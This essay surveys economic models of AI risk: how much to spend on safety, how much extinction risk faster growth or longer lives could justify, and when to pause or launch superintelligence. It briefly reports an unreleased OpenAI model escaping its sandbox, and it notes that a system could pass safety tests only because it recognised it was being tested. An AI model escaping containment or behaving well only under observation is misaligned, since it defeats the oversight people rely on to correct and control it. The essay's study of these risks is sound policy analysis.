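Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often give a different reason for preventing catastrophes, which is that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government can't base policy on this argument. If losing those lives would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures, and voters would remove it from office.

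They add that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the best projects already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further projects reduce one another's benefits. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories cut the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

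The argument works against giving future people overwhelming weight, but a government could give them some weight without ruining its citizens. Shulman and Thornley allow for this by counting what voters would willingly pay for later generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Their claim that returns on spending fall steeply is less certain for AI than for disease. The claim fits a problem with a few cheap and effective solutions. If making AI safe needs a long and expensive research programme, a budget limited by ordinary cost-benefit analysis might run out well before the work is done.

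### What the money buys

At the start of Jones's curve, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $9 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to buy at least that reduction, although their figure covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Gan is even more optimistic about AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), where moving some compute from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent. In all three cases, the rate at which money or compute reduces risk is an assumption.

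Without a measured rate, we can still calculate how much a budget would have to lower the risk to justify its cost. One percentage point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of 3.3 million American lives, worth $33 trillion at $10 million each. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would therefore be justified if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, while $310 billion a year would have to lower it by about 0.09 points. This counts only American lives, so countries sharing the cost could accept a smaller reduction.

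The first few billion dollars probably reduce risk more than the last few, since researchers can start with the most promising work. Jones's curve only allows returns to decline gradually, so it is a poor guide to small budgets. Even if spending 8 per cent of GDP would be a waste, spending 0.08 per cent could still be an excellent investment.

### What developers, foundations and governments spend

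Actual budgets are far smaller. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute, with safety work listed separately. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

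Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If about 70 per cent of that went to research and development, as in the first half of the year, safety compute cost around $420 million for the quarter, or $1.7 billion a year. That would be about 4 per cent of Anthropic's total compute, close to the 5 per cent that Gan assumed in the earlier scenario. The estimate is rough, because one week may not be typical and Anthropic decides what to count as safety.

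OpenAI has recently moved resources in the same direction. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) puts the added compute use from the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That is a large increase, but monitoring covers the models a company already has, so spending on it is weak evidence of how much research the company does on making later models safe.

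Staff counts give another rough measure. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* adds that the first three companies called the count too low but would not provide their own.

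Philanthropists gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, most of it through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, and they plan to give considerably more in 2026. Figures for government spending are less complete. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in research grants from the US National Science Foundation, and several countries now fund institutes that test advanced models.

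Even if the other three companies each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic, the total from all these sources would probably be less than $10 billion a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of US GDP, compared with the 1 per cent that Jones recommends. But the total may already be several times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent and other fixed shares

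A developer can also promise a share of its resources instead of a sum of money. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligent AI, and set up a team called Superalignment. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received the promised compute. OpenAI's management repeatedly turned down its leaders' requests for more chips, even though the team was using far less than 20 per cent. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said the promise was to AI safety in general, not to that team.

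The promise was also vague. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year for four years. And because the promise covered only compute secured by a certain date, it amounted to a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in the two years after the end of 2023, so a fifth of what it had at the start of that period would have been little more than 1 per cent of what it had at the end.

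Newer proposals apply to current compute and include ways to check how it is used. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute to go to serving customers and to safety research whose results are open to outsiders. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat.

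Auditors would still have to decide which research counts as safety. The way OpenAI trained InstructGPT made the model both safer and more useful, and a company that had to meet a safety quota would have a strong incentive to count such work toward it.

### Whether the field could use the money

Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year is nearly eight times what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, and more than 30 times a generous estimate of global spending on AI safety. A government that tried to spend it all on research next year would mostly bid up the pay of the few people who can do the work and the price of chips that are already scarce. Training researchers and building data centres takes years, so if the danger arrives within ten years, money that comes late may buy very little.

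But a country could also give something up for safety by developing AI more slowly, which needs no extra researchers. The loss could be similar to the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans lost during the pandemic. That was mostly business they did without, and no research field had to absorb it. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect the speed of AI development, whereas Jones's model treats AI's contribution to growth as fixed and calculates only how much income to set aside. If safety comes partly from going slower, much of what people give up for it is the growth and medical progress they would otherwise have had.

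## How much risk faster growth is worth

Before turning to safety budgets, Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries the same small chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI before shutting it down for good.

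After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the satisfaction people get from what they consume. For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and assumes that growth stops when the AI does.

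The planner should keep the AI running as long as g is greater than δv, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, one more year of AI costs 1 per cent of 6, which is 6 per cent of consumption, and brings 10 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, it costs 12 per cent, and the planner should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year. (Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration.)

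### Why getting richer makes the gamble worse

If the AI is worth switching on, how long to run it depends on diminishing marginal utility, the assumption that people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. As consumption grows, further gains matter less relative to staying alive, so v rises. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the planner should stop running the AI when v has risen from 6 to 10.

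Economists use γ to measure how quickly the gains from extra consumption shrink. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then u and v both equal 6 + ln c in this case. For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 33 per cent.

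When γ is 2, u = 7 − 1/c and v = 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when people are only 57 per cent richer, so the planner stops the AI after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, the planner stops it after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

The tolerable risk falls this far because satisfaction has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a person's satisfaction is 6 today and could never pass 7, even with infinite consumption. Extinction would take away 6 units and infinite consumption would add only 1, so no one should accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of extinction to get it. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a planner who used it would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers a γ above 1.

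Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, mentions an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. New products may raise the ceiling over time, since even unlimited money could not have bought antibiotics a thousand years ago. An AI that could invent such products would then be worth more than Jones's equations allow.

### Longer lives

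In a second model, Jones's planner adopts AI either permanently or not at all, and the risk of extinction comes all at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for AI that brings 10 per cent growth and for AI that brings infinite consumption immediately.

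| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7.1 per cent risk, half the 1 in 7 above, because ordinary growth would have brought much of the gain anyway.

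Halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk about sixfold when γ is 2 and growth is 10 per cent. Extra years of life aren't limited by the ceiling on satisfaction, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Houlden explains why the figures for tolerable risk settle near a quarter. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and face a 1 per cent chance of death each year, their remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person could then accept a one-in-four chance of losing those 67 years and still expect 50.

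Under Jones's equations, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent when γ is 2. Also raising growth to 10 per cent adds only 3 percentage points. So unless utility is close to logarithmic, the economic case for taking a large risk on AI rests almost entirely on medical gains, and it depends on how many of those gains require the dangerous kind of AI. If weaker systems could find most of the same cures, the planner would have little reason to take the risk, but Jones's model does not include that option.

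Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the tolerable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the discount rate to almost zero lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that people keep having children at the same rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones also considers a case with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

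### Growth without AI, and a pause for safety work

Houlden returns to the first model and adds growth of 2 per cent a year after the AI shuts down, with both growth and risk spread over time. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk each year, and utility is close to logarithmic, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from 31 to 14 per cent. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner should never switch the AI on.

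If the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, the case for AI is weaker in two ways. AI adds 8 points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would destroy a future that would have been richer even without AI. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the break-even risk falls from 1.7 to about 0.8 per cent a year. Ordinary growth would matter much less if AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year.

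Houlden also considers a six-month pause before the planner runs an AI that brings 30 per cent growth. Safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. Houlden reports that the pause is worthwhile only when utility is close to logarithmic, and then only if the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 per cent in some others.

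It looks doubtful that a pause would make the future less valuable. On the assumptions Houlden describes, with γ at 2 and a discount rate of 4 per cent, a pause that cuts the annual risk to 0.9 per cent should raise the value of the future by about 0.2 per cent. The total risk hardly changes, at about 3.3 per cent, because the planner runs the safer AI for 3.7 years instead of 3.4, so most of the benefit of the safety work comes as extra growth.

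In a last exercise, the planner chooses how long to pause, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by either about 10 or about 20 per cent. Houlden's first results favoured a pause only if utility was close to logarithmic or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden other cases in which a pause was worthwhile. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 4 per cent and risk falling by about 10 per cent for each year of waiting, the best pause is about five years. Houlden stresses that these results assume people use the pause for safety work.

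### Learning by waiting

Jones and Houlden assume that the planner knows the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that nobody yet knows whether the new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. (Their example is schools, which might find it impossible to give up chatbots even after learning that these harm students.)

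As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and assume that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has dropped to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors where it would do the least harm therefore adopt first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows.

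In the paper's example, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the yearly damage is one to five times what a sector produces. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly here because the damage grows with its abilities. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year costs $71 in total if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Delaying adoption by a few years gives up little when most of the gains lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

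Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the harm. A tax on using it could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector. A single rate can slow adoption but can't change its order, and the most harmful use could come first. For example, disinformation may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Where separate rates are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people have learned more, and leaving the other sectors free to choose.

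### Learning by using

In that model, people learn at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much depends on this assumption. Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, some of which may appear only when many people use AI. A laboratory test of a social media algorithm, for example, could fail to reveal its effects on a whole society.

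Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, causes damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, AI would be worth adopting when the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. If full adoption reveals the truth and people can then give AI up, it is worth adopting at anything up to 39 per cent. At 30 per cent, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, but there is a 70 per cent chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining another 0.9. (The formula printed in the January 2024 version has a sign wrong and would give a limit of 61 per cent. These figures follow from Gans's equation for expected value.)

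If people can't give AI up once they adopt it, being able to learn from early use makes optimists adopt it more slowly and leads some pessimists to start using it. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI everywhere, but one who can learn should adopt it in about 69 per cent of the economy and wait for the results. At a 26 per cent chance, the planner who couldn't learn wouldn't adopt AI at all, while the one who can should try it in about 47 per cent of the economy.

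Gans therefore favours preparing to deal with harm when it appears. Governments could strengthen social security and cyber defences, and fund alternative designs for AI in case the dominant one goes wrong. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments over a pause.

Learning about AI's harms by using it works when people can notice and survive those harms. If the first clear sign of danger is the loss of control over AI, people will learn of it too late. A government could reasonably follow Gans on chatbots in schools and Acemoglu and Lensman on systems that might escape control, but it would have to know in advance which harms belong in which group.

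### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down, and it may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it keeps much of the profit while others bear much of the harm.

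The regulator first works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge, using only what it knows. It then caps scaling at that level and lets the company choose any level up to the cap. For example, it might allow a tenfold increase this year and another doubling next year if tests find nothing serious. The cap changes as evidence arrives from use or the passage of time.

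Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company knows or wants within these assumptions, society does at least as well in expectation as if the regulator had run the technology itself. The regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knows, because if a company more willing than society to take risks still stays below the cap, it must have a reason to be careful, and society has at least as much reason.

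Some other rules offer the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace. A subsidy for going right up to the limit would fail this test, because if the regulator later removed it, the company would sometimes stop earlier, which would be better for society. The limit also keeps its advantages when waiting gives time to make the technology safer.

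The guarantee holds only if the company is keener than society to develop the technology. A company that captured little of the value of a new medicine might develop it too slowly, and a cap can't speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set and enforce them. In June 2026 they judged that the pause many public figures had called for in 2023 looked premature, since stronger models had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. An adaptive limit could tighten after news such as the escape of an OpenAI model from its sandbox that August.

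### One planner and one average citizen

Jones's planner can switch AI off everywhere, and Acemoglu and Lensman's can decide which industries use it. Jones sets aside the question of how to carry out a shutdown. A real government controls only part of the world's AI, so if it slows down and others don't, its citizens give up growth and still face much of the danger. Gan points to a separate group of models of races, in which rivals respond to one another's choices.

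The planner also adds everyone's gains and losses together. In Jones's first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, but people at different incomes would still disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should accept a yearly risk of extinction of up to 4 per cent, and someone who consumes $80,000 should accept less than 0.8 per cent. The planner's limit of 1.7 per cent is therefore too high for the richer person and lower than the poorer person should accept.

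Growth may not benefit everyone, either. If AI did not improve a person's income or health, that person should accept none of the risk, however much the average rose. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax could make a social media company wait until its use of AI was safer, but the people harmed by disinformation would receive nothing unless the government gave them the revenue.

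## How long to wait if only people alive today count

In Jones's models, most of the case for a dangerous AI comes from longer lives rather than higher incomes. Bostrom leaves out income and asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people alive today the most years of life. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In most of his earlier work he took an impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on our choice.

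Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who is in danger with or without an operation. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play. Whether and when the patient should have the operation depends on how cautious they are, how much their later years matter to them, how good those years would be and whether a better surgeon will be available soon. The models include a term for each of these factors.

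### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers only two options. People have 40 years left on average if nobody ever builds superintelligence (global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30). If someone launches it today and it works, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

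(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, for a life expectancy of 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In the discussion of the paper on the LessWrong forum, Bostrom denied that this makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The figure marks the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and it leaves out caution, fairness and the option of waiting. (It would be the same if AI were certain to kill 97 people in 100 and give the rest 1,400 years each.)

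### The best date

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the wait with the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where t* is the wait in years, p₀ is the probability of extinction if the launch happened today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the death rate after a successful one. The speed of safety progress is r. If safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

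With the life expectancies above, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. Suppose safety work removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, so that r is 0.223. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is about 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, there is no reason to wait.

The formula compares how fast safety work reduces the risk with how many lives are lost by waiting. At a risk of 20 per cent, safety work removes about 4.5 percentage points of risk a year. Each year 2.5 per cent of people die, and four in five of them would have lived on if the system had already been launched, so a year's delay loses the lives of about 2 per cent of people. Waiting is clearly better at that level of risk. As the risk falls, safety work removes less of it each year, and at 9.8 per cent the gain from waiting no longer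 exceeds the loss. Waiting is therefore not worthwhile for a system that starts at 5 per cent.

The balance point doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a system that starts at 50 per cent should also launch at 9.8 per cent, after 7.3 years. The remaining wait gets shorter as the risk falls. After one year, a 20 per cent risk has dropped to 16 per cent, and the formula gives 2.2 more years. One forum reader worried that anyone who repeated the calculation each year would get the same answer each time and never launch, which would be true if the risk stayed the same.

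In the example that starts at 20 per cent, waiting raises average life expectancy from 1,120 to about 1,169 years. About 8 per cent of the people alive at the start die before the launch, so some people lose a lot by waiting even though the average rises.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. For a starting risk of 20 per cent:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
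|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

The best wait is usually short if safety progress is very slow, because people die during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer. It is also short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. The best wait is several decades only when the starting risk is close to 100 per cent and progress is slow. For example, if the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

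### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of people's preferences. One is a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years of life. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years lived now, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. The limit in the launch-or-never model drops from 97 per cent, the paper's most quoted number, to 44 per cent.

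The other two partly offset each other. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, waiting costs more. If people are risk-averse about their own lifespans, so that the tenth extra century is worth less to them than the first, they will wait longer for a safer launch. Adding these features one at a time to the running example, in which the risk falls by 20 per cent a year, gives these results:

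| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 7.8 years | 8.7% |
| Plus life twice as good | 1.5 years | 5.6 years | 14.3% |
| Plus risk aversion | 2.7 years | 6.5 years | 11–12% |

None of these changes turns a wait of a few years into one of decades. There is a case for waiting even if life after AI would be infinitely good. At a 3 per cent discount rate, an immediate launch would then be justified only if the risk were below about 20 per cent, and a starting risk of 50 per cent would still call for a wait of about four years. Once the future is good enough, the decision depends on people's chance of living to enjoy it, which both a failed launch and a long wait reduce.

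### A short pause at the end

The formula assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety work always removes the same share of the remaining risk. Both assumptions are unrealistic, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until the system exists and a deliberate pause before full deployment. Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. During the pause, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety work, so he expects progress to be fast at first and then slow down as the easier problems run out.

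In one of his eight scenarios, the system takes five years to build, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year during that time. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for just under four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. A risk that starts at 50 per cent is down to 39 per cent when the system is ready, 27 per cent after the few months of fastest decline, and 20 per cent a year later. The best pause for that starting risk is 1.3 years, because another year would remove only 1 percentage point. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is about nine months, and if it starts at 5 per cent, less than four months.

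These pauses are short but end in very dangerous launches. In the 50 per cent case, the recommended plan leaves a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. The pause ends there because the assumed rate of progress then drops to 5 per cent a year. If researchers could keep up the 25 per cent rate for longer, a longer pause would be worthwhile.

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the first stage. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to skip the five years of slow progress, get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Starting from 50 per cent, this means launching at a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20, but in the model the benefit of launching several years sooner outweighs the added risk. The plan depends on being able to pause once the system is available. A planner who rushes to get the system and then can't pause, perhaps because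 a rival is close behind, loses both the slow progress and the burst of progress that would have come during the pause.

The planner has known the risk so far, but in the last model the planner knows only that it is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent when the system first exists, with each equally likely. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent.

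The best plan is then to launch if the results are good enough and otherwise keep working, instead of setting a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can launch early, and the average risk rises slightly. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed adaptive speed limit has the same advantage over a fixed date. Real tests could be worse than these if a system behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested.

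Bostrom summarizes his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Too many deaths in the waiting room

The model makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, and the 62 million people who die each year are only 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The choice between launching now and launching in a few years depends on how many people die in those years, and the model's figure is about three times too high.

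With a death rate of 0.8 per cent in the formula, a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year justifies waiting about eight years instead of three, by which time the risk is 3 per cent instead of 10. A starting risk of 5 per cent, which justified no wait before, now justifies about two years. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the wait rises from 1.5 years to about 3.7. The correction doesn't affect the 97 per cent limit, which depends only on life expectancy, and most waits are still well short of a generation. But it weakens the advice to launch at once in many cases where the risk is modest.

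### Does success bring long life?

In the models, death rates fall on the day of a successful launch. Real treatments would need trials, factories and clinics, as Bostrom says of the medical advances that slightly weaker AI might bring. This lag makes little difference to the best wait. If treatments took 20 years to reach people after the launch, the best wait in the running example would rise only from 3.2 to 3.3 years, because each year of delay would still push everyone's treatment back by a year.

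How far treatments extend life matters much more. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be eight years. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the best wait in the running example would be 3.1 years. One forum reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. The reader also said that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer almost everywhere, which is wrong for the running example.

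The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking.

All the models treat death as the worst outcome. Some readers objected that AI could bring something worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it, and adding that possibility would lower the tolerable risk. But Bostrom points out that his risk figures refer to extinction, and that an AI with the wrong aims might leave many people alive. Allowing for that would raise the tolerable risk. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent should therefore not simply enter 20 per cent as p₀.

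### Is a very long life worth that much?

Bostrom models risk aversion by assuming that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures caution. (Jones's γ plays the same role for consumption.) Bostrom takes a typical γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics, which makes a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times.

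He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse it too, but would accept the same bet at a 40 per cent chance of death, which is still a bold gamble. To turn down a 10 per cent chance of death for a doubled lifespan, a person would need a γ of about 0.85. The highest value in the paper is 0.35, so none of its tables may describe people who consider themselves reasonably careful.

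Some people also think that a life can be complete, so that years beyond 70 or so add little. If so, the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that this view comes from the pain, loneliness and decline that now go with old age, which the treatments would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living even in poor health, but little evidence of what anyone would risk to live past 800.

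### Medicine without superintelligence

Most of the models assume that without superintelligence, people will keep dying at today's rate. Several forum readers thought this was the weakest assumption, since ordinary research, or AI that is useful in medicine but not superintelligent, might also extend life. If such advances raised life expectancy to 200 years, the limit in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97 to 86 per cent. The effect on timing could be larger, because fewer people would die during the wait.

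Bostrom examines how a lower death rate would affect the best time to launch. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a very safe launch would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 just as the system became ready would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 per cent makes this increase larger where the risk is very high, and a starting risk of 80 per cent would then justify a pause of 22 years.

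Readers replied that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety work in detail. Some added that cryonics, preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, might let people who die during a long wait still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already work. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, any pause should come as late as possible, so that people have that AI while they wait.

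A world with better AI could also become more dangerous. If new weapons or a major war doubled the death rate once the system was ready, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 20 per cent starting risk would shrink from about nine months to less than four. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, since medical advances take years to spread. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to favour a longer pause, even if they accept his ethics.

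### One perspective, and what readers take from it

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the models' perspective, because they count only people alive today and measure those people's well-being rather than what they want. He predicts that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He argues that overruling them to raise their life expectancy would be extreme paternalism, and he finds it shocking that the paper he is criticizing contains nothing about asking for their consent.

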